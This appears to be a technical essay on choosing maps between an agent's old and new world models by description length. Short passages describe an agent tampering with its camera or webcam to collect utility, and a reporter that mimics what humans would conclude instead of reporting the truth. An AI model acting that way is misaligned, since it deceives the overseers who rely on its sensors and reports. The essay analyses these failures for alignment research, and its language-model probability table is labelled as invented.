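# Computable approximations to description length for choosing maps between neural world models

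## Why an agent needs a map between world models, and how a two-part code would choose it

A world model is the part of an agent that represents the state of its environment and predicts what follows. In present systems it is usually a neural network, and its states are patterns of activation inside that network. A designer can specify the agent's goal with a utility function, which assigns a number to each of these states, and the agent then plans to reach states with high numbers. This works as long as the agent keeps the same world model. But an agent that learns may replace its model with a better one, and the new model may contain none of the states that the utility function assigns numbers to. This problem is called an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means the set of states and objects that a model uses to describe the world.

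One approach is to build a *bridge*, a map from the new model's states to the old model's states, and give each new state the utility of its old counterpart. But many bridges can predict equally well and still lead the agent to pursue quite different things. One proposal is to choose the bridge with the shortest description, counting both the map and whatever it leaves unexplained. No program can compute the exact length of a shortest description, so a designer needs computable substitutes and some idea of how far to trust the maps chosen with them.

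### De Blanc's formulation

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its utility function depends on temperature, and therefore on the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may have no term for them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats ontological crises as a special case of a wider problem, which is that models at different levels of detail do not match, so an agent that uses several of them must translate between them.

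De Blanc argues against defining utility over the agent's sensory inputs, although doing so would remove the need for a map, since the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the model. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical universal agent, works this way and maximises the values that arrive in a reward channel. De Blanc objects that designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may seek to manipulate. The LessWrong page *ontology identification* makes the same objection with diamonds. An AIXI that wants pictures of diamonds can get them by having something seize its webcam and show it pictures. If utility has to be defined over the world as the model represents it, the agent still needs a map.

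The utility function U assigns a real number to each state of the old model, O₀. The map φ takes states of the new model, O₁, to states of O₀, so U(φ(s)) gives a utility for each new state s. The map runs from new to old because U accepts only old states as input. De Blanc lets φ be stochastic, so that it gives a probability distribution over old states for each new state s, and the utility of s is the average of U over that distribution.

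U′(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) · U(o)

To choose φ, he considers only finite models with hidden states. On each time step the agent issues a motor symbol x. The model then moves to its next hidden state with probabilities that depend on x and the previous state, and emits a sensor symbol with probabilities that depend on the current state. One transition matrix Tˣ per motor symbol and a single output matrix A describe the model completely. Both models use the same motor and sensor symbols.

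De Blanc wants φ to be as much like an isomorphism (a relabelling that preserves all structure) as possible. He therefore adds a second map φ⁻¹ from old states to new, which need not be a true inverse, and requires that each model can simulate the other. Translate a new state into the old model, let the old model predict the effect of action x, translate the result back, and it should agree with what the new model predicts directly. The best pair of maps minimises the total disagreement:

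Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The printed formula has an extra factor in the two output terms, which the matrix dimensions do not allow, so the version here follows de Blanc's prose.) D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence of P from Q is the average number of extra bits needed to encode an outcome drawn from P with a code built for Q. De Blanc's score is therefore already a kind of code length, but it penalizes only wrong predictions and not the complexity of φ.

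In De Blanc's test case, an agent believes a corridor has four cells and then learns it has five. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Hill climbing from random starting values found several local optima. The best result of ten runs mapped each end cell to the matching end of the old corridor and split the middle cell about evenly between the two old inner cells. The carried-over utility was 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, which is what most people would want. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not tractable for large models. A neural world model has real-valued activations, so it has no finite list of states to put in a matrix.

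### When several maps predict equally well

More runs of the search may fix a local optimum, but they do not help when several maps share the best possible score. This happens whenever the old model has a symmetry, a relabelling of its states that leaves all its predictions unchanged. Applying the relabelling after φ and undoing it before φ⁻¹ keeps the score the same but may change which states receive which utilities. De Blanc's corridor has no such symmetry, because his agent has separate commands for left and right and its sensors distinguish the left end from the right end.

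Take those aids away and the tie appears. The following example will recur throughout. A corridor has eight cells, numbered 0 to 7, and the agent has two commands. "Stay" leaves it where it is. "Step" moves it to the cell on its left or the cell on its right with equal probability; at an end cell, the half of the steps that would hit the wall leave it in place. The old model stores the position, a number from 0 to 7. The new model stores six bits. Three of them, b2, b1 and b0, hold the position in binary, and the other three, c2, c1 and c0, hold the position that a camera reports. There are 64 possible new states, but only eight of them ever occur while the camera is right. Three maps from new states to old ones matter here:

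- the position map, `4*b2+2*b1+b0`
- the mirror map, `7-(4*b2+2*b1+b0)`
- the report map, `4*c2+2*c1+c0`

Movement in this corridor is symmetric, so swapping left and right leaves every transition probability unchanged. The position map and the mirror map therefore predict equally well if the only evidence is how each model's states change under the two commands, and de Blanc's score cannot distinguish between them.

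The same ambiguity arises in image translation. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, consider networks that learn to turn one kind of picture into another, such as horses into zebras, from two unmatched collections. The usual training methods require the outputs to look like members of the target collection, and a second network to be able to map them back to the originals. Neither requirement determines which zebra belongs to which horse. If Π swaps target images of similar likelihood, then the learned map followed by Π also meets both requirements, as long as the return map undoes Π first. A network that turns handbags into matching shoes could therefore render all stripes as checkerboards and all checkerboards as stripes.

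The methods nevertheless tend to find the pairing that people expect. Galanti and colleagues conjecture that this pairing is the simplest map that fits, and that networks of the right size can express little else. They use the number of layers as an explicit proxy for Kolmogorov complexity. In their toy example, the network maps one line segment onto another. Infinitely many maps preserve the uniform distribution, but a network with one hidden layer of two units can express exactly two of them, the straight map and the mirror image that sends x to 1−x. *Estimating the Success of Unsupervised Image to Image Translation* (Benaim, Galanti and Wolf, 2017) gives another toy example, in which a diagonal segment is mapped onto two perpendicular ones. Again there are two possible maps, which differ only by a reflection of the input.

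So in both cases, a preference for simplicity ruled out infinitely many rival maps but not the mirror map. Galanti and colleagues expect near-perfect symmetries to be rare in natural data, which would make such surviving maps rare too. But their claim is about images, and neither paper concerns agents or utility functions.

There may also be no good map. *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* quotes the abstract of a paper on "natural latents", which considers two Bayesian agents that make the same predictions about the observable world but may use different hidden variables. The paper gives conditions that guarantee one agent's hidden variables are a function of the other's, so agreement in prediction is presumably not enough to guarantee this by itself. The problem does not arise in the corridor, because the new model was built to contain the old position.

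### Description length and the two-part criterion

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine (one that can simulate every other machine) output x and halt. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proposed the idea independently in the 1960s. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates it with sequences of 10,000 bits. A one-line loop can print a sequence that repeats 0001, so that sequence has low complexity. For a sequence of fair coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence that prints it.

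A program that receives y as input may need fewer bits to produce x, and the smallest number of bits that is enough is the conditional complexity K(x|y). *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, by Grünwald and Vitányi, defines the complexity K(f) of a function f as the length of the shortest program that computes f. A bridge φ is a function, so K(φ) is the natural ideal measure of its description length.

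Changing the machine changes all these lengths by at most a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of a Java compiler written in LISP, which means the shortest LISP program for any object exceeds the shortest Java program by at most a fixed amount that covers the compiler. The constant hardly matters for long data, but for maps as short as the three above, it can exceed any difference in length between them.

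A two-part code first describes a hypothesis H and then describes the data D with the help of H. The two-part minimum description length principle picks the H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), where L is length in bits. Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to scattered points. A polynomial of high degree fits closely, which makes L(D|H) small, but its many coefficients make L(H) large. A straight line has a small L(H) and a large L(D|H), and the degree that minimises the sum usually lies between the two. If H assigns probabilities to the data, L(D|H) is −log₂ P(D|H).

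For a bridge the code should be conditional, because the agent already has the new states. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe the set-up for labelled data: Alice and Bob both hold the inputs, and Alice sends Bob a model and then the labels, encoded with that model. Put new states for the inputs and old states for the labels, and the criterion for bridges follows. Choose the φ that minimises

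L(φ) + L(old states | φ, new states)

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify the map, including its rule, its constants and any exceptions it lists. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the corresponding term for a function as the length of the shortest hypothesis that yields it, so writing a simple map in a clumsy way doesn't increase the term. The second term is the number of bits needed to correct what the map gets wrong and supply what it leaves open.

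For a rough comparison of map and correction lengths, suppose the agent has recorded 1,000 pairs of states in the corridor and the camera was right throughout. Without a map, Alice needs 3 bits for each old state, or 3,000 bits in all. The position map takes 12 characters as plain text, or 96 bits at 8 bits each, and needs no corrections. A literal table with one old cell for each of the 64 new states takes 192 bits and can fit the record just as well. It can assign any old cells to the 56 new states that never occurred, so 8⁵⁶ different tables fit perfectly. The length of the map is the only reason to prefer the formula. The mirror map takes 128 bits as text and is wrong on every pair, since no cell in a corridor of eight is its own mirror image. Even if Bob knows that it is always wrong, seven cells remain possible for each state, and the corrections take about 2,800 bits. If the position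 map had failed on a single pair, Alice could have identified that pair and the right cell in about 13 bits.

A two-part message acts as a program that lets Bob produce the old states from the new ones, so K(old states | new states) can exceed the two-part length by at most a constant. The description is split in two because the agent needs the map but not the corrections.

### With and without paired data

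The calculation above relied on paired data, meaning states of both models recorded on the same inputs, so that each new state has a known old counterpart. An agent can collect pairs by running the old model beside the new one for a while. De Blanc's scheme has no pairs, because the programmer specifies a utility function on one model and a procedure translates it to all the others before anyone switches the agent on. Pairs are also missing when the old model no longer runs or when the two models take different kinds of input.

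Without pairs, Alice has no old states to send, so the second term has to measure something else. It can measure the disagreement between the two models' dynamics, for example with de Blanc's sum of divergences, which is then added to L(φ). In the corridor, this disagreement is zero for both the position map and the mirror map, so the position map scores better only because its formula is four characters shorter. If the new model happened to store its position bits inverted, this small difference would favour the mirror map instead.

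Recorded pairs rule out the mirror map but not the report map. While the camera is right, c2, c1 and c0 equal b2, b1 and b0, so the report map fits every recorded pair, as the position map does. The two maps' formulas are also exactly the same length, so both terms of the code are equal for the two maps.

What hangs on this is the utility. Let U be 1 for cell 7 and 0 for all other cells.

| Map | Fits the dynamics, no pairs | Fits the pairs, camera right | Earns utility 1 |
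|---|---|---|---|
| Position | yes | yes | standing in cell 7 |
| Mirror | yes | no | standing in cell 0 |
| Report | yes, while the camera is right | yes | a camera report of 7 |

Under the mirror map, the agent steps back and forth until it reaches the wrong end of the corridor, and stays there. The report map's error is harder to detect, because the agent still goes to cell 7 as long as the camera works. But eight of the 64 new states have a report of 7, and in seven of them the agent is in a different cell. If the agent finds a way to alter the camera, it can collect the same utility from any cell.

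*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a closely related problem. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, a learned model predicts what the vault's camera will show, and a second component, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is happening there. The developers train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms, much as the position map reads the b bits. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video, much as the report map reads the c bits. Both give the same answers on the training scenes, so they have the same loss.

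Recording some pairs while the camera is wrong solves the problem only if the old model has another source for the position. If it gets the position from the same camera, its state follows the false report, so the report map fits the new pairs perfectly and the position map needs about 13 bits for each one. More of these pairs then make the code more likely to choose the wrong map. Christiano and colleagues note the same effect in their setting, where any mistake by the human labellers favours the human simulator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a later formal treatment, separates observable variables from latent ones, which are hidden from the person dealing with the system. It shows that correct feedback during training can, under certain circumstances, give an agent an incentive to answer honestly. In the corridor, correct feedback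 would mean true positions recorded while the camera was wrong.

### Why a computable substitute is needed

No program can take an arbitrary string and return its Kolmogorov complexity, so a designer cannot set L(φ) to K(φ) and look for the minimum. Grünwald adds that with small samples the ideal choice may depend on arbitrary details of the programming language. He proposes using a description language less expressive than a general-purpose programming language, restricted enough that the shortest description is always computable. Such a language cannot capture some regularities.

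The designer must still choose a code for maps. Grünwald regards this choice as the weak point of two-part codes because the same hypothesis can have a short description under one code and a long one under another. Yang and colleagues point out that when the map is a neural network, the designer must also round its parameters to some precision before sending them, and that this precision affects the trade-off between the two terms.

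No published study appears to use any of the four substitutes below to carry a utility function from one neural world model to another. Most of the evidence on them comes from image classification, probing (training small models to read information out of a network's activations) and comparing representations. Language models can serve as compressors, so they can assign a length to a map written as text or code. Linear and affine stitching layers, which are small trained maps between two frozen networks, narrow the candidates to a family that an optimiser can search, with a penalty on parameters in place of L(φ). Variational codes send each parameter only as precisely as the data require. Prequential codes send no parameters. Instead, Alice and Bob train the same model on the data sent so far and use it to encode the next block, so the map's length is counted in the extra bits needed early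 on, when the model predicts poorly.

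## What can be guaranteed when the shortest code cannot be computed

A compressed file and the program that unpacks it together describe the original file, so their combined length is an upper bound on the original's Kolmogorov complexity. Likewise, the length of any computable code for a map is an upper bound on the map's complexity. A designer who compares two maps by these lengths is comparing upper bounds, and the comparison is reliable only if the designer knows roughly how far each bound is above the true complexity.

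### Upper bounds without lower bounds

*How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a procedure for lowering the upper bound on K(x) for a string x. The procedure runs every program at most slightly longer than x for t steps and records the length of the shortest one that has output x so far. Raising t never increases this length, and at some finite t it equals K(x). A function is *upper semicomputable* if a program can approach it from above in this way, and *lower semicomputable* if a program can approach it from below. A function with both properties is computable.

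It is difficult to know when to stop because no general method can determine whether a short program still running at step t will output x later or run forever. Vitányi also shows that, for every t and every margin, infinitely many strings have estimates that are still too high by more than that margin.

K has no useful computable lower bound, because any such bound stays below some constant, however complex the strings become. Bauwens and Blinnikov (2020) give a short proof in *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated*. Suppose a program B computed a lower bound on K that took arbitrarily large values. A second program could then take a number m, search for the first string to which B assigns at least m, and output it. That string has complexity at least m. But the second program has a fixed length, and writing down m takes only about log₂ m bits, or 20 bits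 when m is a million, so for large enough m the program and m together describe the string in fewer than m bits, a contradiction. The same search works if B only approaches its values from below.

Suppose a compressor gives 100 bits for one map and 120 bits for another. The true shortest lengths might be 90 and 40. The compressor ranks the maps correctly only if it overestimates the second length by at most 20 bits more than the first, and no general procedure can bound these overestimates. More computing time may lower either number, so the ranking can change at any stage of the search.

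This can happen even in the corridor. Suppose the agent has recorded only 50 pairs of states, and the designer's code can write a map only as a full table of 64 entries. Without a map, the old states take 150 bits. The table for the position map takes 192 bits, so the shorter code uses no map. But the same map takes only 96 bits as a formula, which makes it the better choice.

Such errors are rare among strings picked uniformly at random. Fewer than one string in 2ᶜ has a complexity more than c bits below its length, so the length alone is a good estimate for most strings. *On Approximate Uncomputability of the Kolmogorov Complexity Function* (Ishkuvatov and Musatov, 2019) proves that no computable function does much better. Any computable estimate is wrong by more than d bits on a share of strings of the order of 2⁻²ᵈ at least, or 2⁻ᵈ if the estimate is never too low. A time limit on programs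 leaves a similar gap, because lifting the limit shortens the shortest description by at least d bits for a share of strings of the order of 2⁻ᵈ. But nearly all random strings have no pattern, and a simple map is one of the rare exceptions, so accuracy on most strings is little evidence of accuracy on simple maps.

Two other approaches seem unsuited to short maps. The first estimates K from the outputs of many small Turing machines, using the coding theorem: K(x) equals, up to a constant, −log₂ of the probability that a universal machine running a random program outputs x. Vitányi objects that the experiments concern complexities below about 20 bits, while the constant is much larger than 100 bits. The position map, at 96 bits, is also smaller than the constant, so it is too short for this method. The second approach computes a list of programs for a given string, at least one of which is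 guaranteed to output the string and to be within a constant of the shortest program's length. The list's size grows with the square of the string's length, and Ishkuvatov and Musatov note that this is too long to learn anything about the string's complexity from it.

### A shorter code can select a worse model

Shortening a two-part code does not always improve the map, as Adriaans and Vitányi (2009) show in *Approximation of the two-part MDL code*, although the model with the shortest code of all has almost the best fit. A search through all programs eventually reaches that model, but nobody can tell when it has done so. The guarantee for the asymptotically optimal Transformer objectives in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* also holds only in the limit, as the network's resources grow.

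In Adriaans and Vitányi's simplest setting, the data are a single string x and a model is a finite set M of strings that contains x. The two-part code spends |p| bits on a program p that lists M, and then log₂|M| bits on the position of x in the list. They measure fit by the *randomness deficiency*:

δ(x | M) = log₂|M| − K(x | M)

If x is a typical member of M, there is no shorter way to pick it out than by its position in a list of M's members, and the deficiency is close to zero. A large deficiency means that x has regularities that M does not capture. For a bridge, the map replaces M and the corrections replace the position in the list, so a large deficiency means that the corrections still contain a pattern that a better map would capture. This analogy is reasonable because *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* extends its results on finite sets to computable functions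 with only a logarithmic loss of precision.

Their example uses a string x of n bits, divided into three equal parts u, v and w with complexities n/9, 4n/9 and n/9. One model contains all n-bit strings, another those that begin with u, and a third those that begin with uv. The compressor shortens the bits that a model fixes by 10%, so a model that fixes i bits takes 0.9i bits to describe, and the position of x within the model takes another n − i bits. All lengths omit terms of order log n.

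| What the model fixes | Total with the 10% compressor | Total with the shortest codes | Randomness deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | n | n | n/3 |
| u | 29n/30 | 7n/9 | n/9 |
| u and v | 28n/30 | 8n/9 | 2n/9 |

Among these three, the compressor picks the model that fixes u and v. The shortest codes pick the model that fixes only u, which has half the deficiency. (Their list also contains a model that fixes the whole string. It would win under both codes, at 0.9n and 2n/3.)

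The published figures cannot all be right, though. Each part is n/3 bits long, so a program can quote v in about n/3 bits, and v's complexity cannot be 4n/9. Choosing other complexities does not help. When a model fixes more bits at the front of the string, the position gets shorter by that many bits, and K(x | M) falls by no more than that, up to a logarithmic term, so the deficiency can rise by at most a logarithmic term.

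The example works with a small change. Let the last model fix v and w instead of u and v, and let n = 900. Let u be 100 coin tosses followed by 200 zeros, and let v and w each be 270 coin tosses followed by 30 zeros. The compressor drops the last tenth of a part if that tenth is all zeros, so it stores each part in 270 bits. The shortest codes need about 100 bits for u and about 270 each for v and w.

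| What the model fixes | Total with the 10% compressor | Total with the shortest codes | Randomness deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 900 | 900 | 260 |
| u | 870 | 700 | 60 |
| v and w | 840 | 840 | 200 |

The deficiency is now the number of zeros that the model leaves unexplained. The compressor saves 30 bits on any part, so it favours the model that fixes the most parts, which leaves the 200 zeros in u unexplained. The shortest codes favour fixing u, as in the original.

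Adriaans and Vitányi have a second example that does not depend on the faulty figures. The data are half of the n-bit strings that have an even number of 1s, and the models are finite automata, simple machines that accept some strings and reject others. One automaton lists all the data as a tree, which takes at least n·2ⁿ bits. Another has two states and only checks that the number of 1s is even, so about 2ⁿ⁻¹ more bits are needed to specify which even strings are in the data. Its total is still far shorter than the tree's. That total is the same whichever half of the even strings makes up the data, but the quality of the fit can differ. If the half is random, the two-state automaton fits as well as the tree. If it is the first half in alphabetical order, the automaton's deficiency is about 2ⁿ⁻¹ bits, because it does not include the simple rule that defines that half.

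There is a condition under which a shorter code does guarantee a better fit. Let L₁ be the total length with the current model M₁, whose program is p₁, and let L₂ be the total with a new model. For a single string of n bits, the new model has the smaller deficiency if

L₂ ≤ L₁ − (|p₁| − K(M₁)) − 10 log₂ n

The term in brackets is how much longer the current model's program is than the shortest one. In the corrected example, fixing u takes 270 bits when 100 would be enough, so the excess is 170 bits. The logarithmic term adds another 98 bits. Switching from u to v and w saves only 30 bits, far less than the 268 required. In general, a designer cannot check the condition, because that would require a lower bound on K(M₁).

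The condition can be checked in one special case. K(M₁) is never negative, so the excess is at most |p₁|, and the condition holds whenever the whole new code is at least 10 log₂ n bits shorter than the second part of the old code. For the 1,000 recorded pairs from the corridor, the mirror map leaves about 2,800 bits of corrections, while the position map needs 96 bits in total. The position map is therefore a better fit, even if the mirror map has a much shorter description than anyone has found. (This ignores constants, as the theorem does in places.) This check can rule out maps that fit badly, but it can never choose between maps that fit equally well. For example, the position map and the report map both leave no corrections, so neither map's total code can be shorter than the other's corrections, which take zero bits.

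Minimising the total length still gives a weaker guarantee. Adriaans and Vitányi show that the deficiency plus K(x) is at most the current total, again up to a constant. Since K(x) doesn't depend on the model, a shorter total lowers the upper bound on the deficiency. In the corrected example K(x) is about 640, so the bounds for the three models are 260, 230 and 200. The actual deficiencies are 260, 60 and 200, so the deficiency can rise even when the bound falls.

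### Ratios and differences of complexities

Adriaans and Vitányi advise against estimating the deficiency directly and minimising that. The deficiency is a known number minus a complexity, and the search gives only an upper bound on the complexity, so it gives only a lower bound on the deficiency. A model can then appear to fit well merely because the search has not yet found the pattern it misses. The smallest deficiency achievable at a given model complexity is not semicomputable from above or below.

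The same problem affects any claim that one map is a given number of bits simpler than another. Suppose φ₀ is a fixed map of small, known complexity. If a program could approach K(φ₀) − K(φ) from above for every map φ, it would give a lower bound on K(φ) that grew without limit, and no program computes such a bound. Swapping the two maps shows that no program can always approach the difference from below either. A designer may know the difference for particular maps by other means, but no general procedure can guarantee a bound on either side.

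Dividing one complexity by another doesn't help either. A designer might want a ratio in order to compare bridges between models of different sizes, since a difference of 50 bits means more for a short map than for a long one. The best-known measure of this kind is the normalized information distance between two strings:

N(x, y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}

The normalized information distance between two strings is close to 0 when each is easy to compute from the other, and close to 1 when they have nothing in common. Terwijn, Torenvliet and Vitányi (2010), in *Normalized Information Distance is Not Semicomputable*, prove that no program can approach this distance from above for all pairs of strings, and that none can do so from below.

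Bauwens and Blinnikov give short versions of both proofs. The distance from a string x to itself is roughly 1/K(x), so approximating it from above would again give a growing lower bound on K. The proof for approximation from below uses pairs of n-bit strings at a distance of at least 1/2, which exist for all large n. If a program could approximate distances from below, it could search for such a pair given only n. But a pair found this way is simple, and either string is enough to compute the other, so their distance is close to 0 when n is large. This contradicts the requirement that the distance be at least 1/2.

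Allowing an error hardly helps, because no semicomputable function stays within any fixed error below 1/2 of the true distance. An error of 1/2 is trivial to achieve, since the distance lies between 0 and 1 and a program can always output 1/2. If every K in the formula is replaced with its current upper bound, the estimate converges in the limit as the search runs. Before then it can rise or fall, because a new pattern may lower the numerator or the denominator. For example, current bounds of 60 and 120 bits give a ratio of 0.5. If the true values are 10 and 100, the distance is 0.1, and if they are 55 and 60, it is 0.92.

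One reason to rank maps by the plain total length of the two-part code is that a sum of upper bounds is still an upper bound, and further search can lower it but never raise it. A normalised score or an estimated margin does not have this property.

People do use the ratio with an ordinary compressor in place of K, and it works well. Terwijn and colleagues mention applications in hurricane forecasting, music and genomics. Since the theorems rule out a guarantee for all strings, any explanation of this success has to assume something about the strings that occur in practice.

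### Guarantees for data from a restricted source

Bloem, Mota and colleagues (2014), in *A Safe Approximation for Kolmogorov Complexity*, assume that the data come from a source in a known class of models. Under this assumption, they construct a computable approximation to K. The probability that it is off by more than k bits falls exponentially with k. They apply the same method to the normalized information distance.

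A standard argument shows how such a bound can arise. Suppose x comes from a source with a computable distribution P, and encode it in −log₂ P(x) bits. Take any other code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and let ℓ(x) be the length of x in that code. If the other code saves at least k bits on x, then P(x) is at most 2⁻ᵏ · 2^−ℓ(x). The values 2^−ℓ(x) add up to at most 1, so the probability that the source produces a string on which the other code saves at least k bits is at most 2⁻ᵏ. Shortest programs can serve as such a code, so the bound also holds for K.

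This is the kind of assurance that was missing for the maps of 100 and 120 bits. Ignoring constants, the ranking can be wrong only if the 120-bit map has more than 20 bits of slack. The probability of that is below one in a million if the map came from the assumed source.

An optimiser, however, compares many candidate maps and keeps the one with the best score, instead of drawing one at random. Among a million candidates from the source, one could easily have 20 bits of slack, but the probability that any of them has 40 bits is again below about one in a million. Selection therefore adds only 20 bits to the slack we must allow for, which is very little for a map with thousands of weights. The assumption about the source matters far more, because the bound does not limit the size of the error if the real source lies outside the class. Vitányi remarks that the analysis by Bloem and colleagues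 has not been applied to produce concrete model classes.

Vitányi's own defence of compressors is less formal. He assumes that natural data contain mainly regularities that a good compressor finds, and no complicated mathematical constructions such as the digits of π. A short program can print any number of these digits, but a general-purpose compressor shrinks them about as little as random digits. If natural data contain nothing of this kind, the compressed length is not far above K. Terwijn and colleagues suggest the same and say that it can be "speculated upon but not proven".

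### Do the weights of a trained network qualify?

Vitányi's argument concerns natural data, but a network's weights are the output of a long computation. Whether they meet his assumption depends on the patterns that computation produces in them.

Training usually begins with weights from a pseudo-random number generator, a short program that turns a small seed into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. A linear map between two activation vectors of 768 numbers each has 589,824 weights, or about 19 million bits at 32 bits per weight. Before training, the generator's code and a seed of perhaps 64 bits describe all of these weights exactly, much as a short program can describe the digits of π. A compressor can exploit the uneven spread of the values but will not recover the seed, so its upper bound on the description length is too high by millions of bits.

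Terwijn and colleagues prove that strings of this kind exist for every computable time limit. Given n, a procedure can run every program shorter than n bits up to the limit and output the first n-bit string that none of them produces. This procedure is a description of the string, and its length is constant given n. But it takes longer than the limit to run, and no program shorter than n bits produces the string within the limit. A compressor with that time limit would have to treat the string as random.

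Training may remove the seed's effect on the weights. If a linear map minimises squared error and the recorded pairs determine all its weights, training that converges leads to the same weights from any starting point, apart from rounding. If the pairs don't determine all the weights, gradient descent changes the map only in the directions that the recorded states span, and the initial values remain in all other directions. These leftover values correspond to the free entries in the corridor's table for the 56 new states that never occurred. A compressor uses almost as many bits for them as storing them uncompressed would take, although a seed would describe them. Starting from zero, or adding a penalty that pulls unused weights to zero, replaces them with a pattern that any compressor can find.

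Rerunning the training does not give a short description of the rest of the map, because Bob would need the recorded old states, which are the data Alice is trying to send. If all candidates have the same size and starting point, the slack from the seed is likely to be similar for all of them and largely cancel in a comparison. It is more likely to distort the ranking when a designer compares a large trained map with a small one or with a formula.

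Bloem and colleagues' assumption runs into the same difficulty. An obvious class for the initial weights is independent normal distributions, because the generator imitates them. But the actual source is a choice among 2⁶⁴ seeds. For every map it produces, the normal code is millions of bits longer than the shortest description. If the weights really came from a distribution in the class, the theorem would make a gap of even 40 bits rare. The distribution of trained weights is even harder to write down. In principle a program could compute it by running the training from every seed, but this is not feasible, and no simpler class is known to contain it.

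A similar question arises for the second part of the code, because the recorded states come from natural inputs that the old network has processed. If Bob can recover enough of the input from the new state, Alice could send the old network once, and Bob could use it to compute every old state without further corrections. With enough recorded pairs, this description would be shorter than one that includes corrections, even if a compressor found no pattern in them.

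## Language models as compressors of a written map

A compressor may find no pattern in the weights of a trained map, but some maps are simple enough to write as a formula. A language model can then assign a length to the formula's text. Language models are neural networks that predict the next token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) of a text, and any model that predicts text can also compress it without loss.

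### From predictions to a code

Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor. It assigns each text an interval between 0 and 1 whose width is the text's probability under the model. The encoder starts with the whole range, divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the part that belongs to the actual next symbol. It then divides that part in the same way for the following symbol, and so on until the text ends. Finally, it sends a binary number that identifies the last interval. The decoder has the same model, so it can make the same divisions and recover each symbol by checking which part contains the number.

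*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through an example with the string AIXI. Its toy model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the interval shrinks from [0, 1) to [0, 0.45). After an A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, and the interval becomes [0.09, 0.36). After all four letters it is [0.322, 0.341). The encoder then repeatedly halves the range from 0 to 1, writing 0 when it keeps the lower half and 1 when it keeps the upper half, until the remaining piece lies inside the final interval. After seven halvings it has written 0101010, which is 7 bits, compared with 32 bits for the four letters as plain text.

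The final interval is 0.019 wide, and −log₂ 0.019 is about 5.7. In general, a text with probability p takes fewer than −log₂ p + 2 bits. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so −log₂ p is a sum with one term per token. Developers train language models to make this sum small on the training text.

*The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) connects this sum to Kolmogorov complexity by replacing the universal machine with the language model and treating the random bits that drive its choice of tokens as the program. The shortest program for a text is then the shortest string of random bits that forces the model to output that text, and its length is less than two bits above −log₂ p. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this quantity is easy to compute.

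### What a bridge would cost

To price a bridge, a designer first puts a description of both world models in the language model's context, which is the text the model reads before it predicts. The designer then adds the map, written as a program, a formula or a plain sentence, with a marker for its end, and sums the bits:

L(φ) = Σᵢ −log₂ p(tᵢ | context, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the map. The context adds nothing to the description length as long as Alice and Bob both already have it. The corrections work as before.

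No published study appears to have measured the description length of a bridge in this way, so **the probabilities in the following table are invented**. They illustrate the calculation for two of the corridor maps, the position map `4*b2+2*b1+b0` and the mirror map `7-(4*b2+2*b1+b0)`. If a row covers several tokens, its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities.

| Piece of text | Position map | Bits | Mirror map | Bits |
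|---|---|---|---|---|
| `7` | | | 1/64 | 6 |
| `-(` | | | 1/8 | 3 |
| `4` | 1/8 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| `*b2` | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| `+2*b1+b0` | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| End (for the mirror map, `)` and end) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Total | | 8 | | 14 |

As plain text, the two formulas take 96 and 128 bits. The language model shortens both because much of each formula is predictable. For example, `2*b1` is an obvious continuation after `4*b2+`. The remaining gap of 6 bits means that the model assigns the position map's text 64 times the probability of the mirror map's. With paired data, this gap would hardly matter next to the mirror map's 2,800 bits of corrections, but without pairs it determines which map is chosen.

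Plain text length could not separate the position map from the report map, `4*c2+2*c1+c0`, but a language model can. If the context describes the b bits as the position and the c bits as the camera's report, the model may give `*b2` a probability of 1/4 and `*c2` only 1/16. The report map would then take 10 bits to encode, compared with 8 for the position map.

The 2 bits come from the description, not from the structure of the maps, so this is less progress on the hardest of the three comparisons than it appears. If the designer swaps the two labels, the preference swaps too. A designer who knows which bits hold the true position doesn't need the code lengths to choose a map. With a neural world model, it may be that nobody knows, but someone still has to write the description of its states, and any mistake in it carries over to the code lengths.

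### Counting the size of the language model

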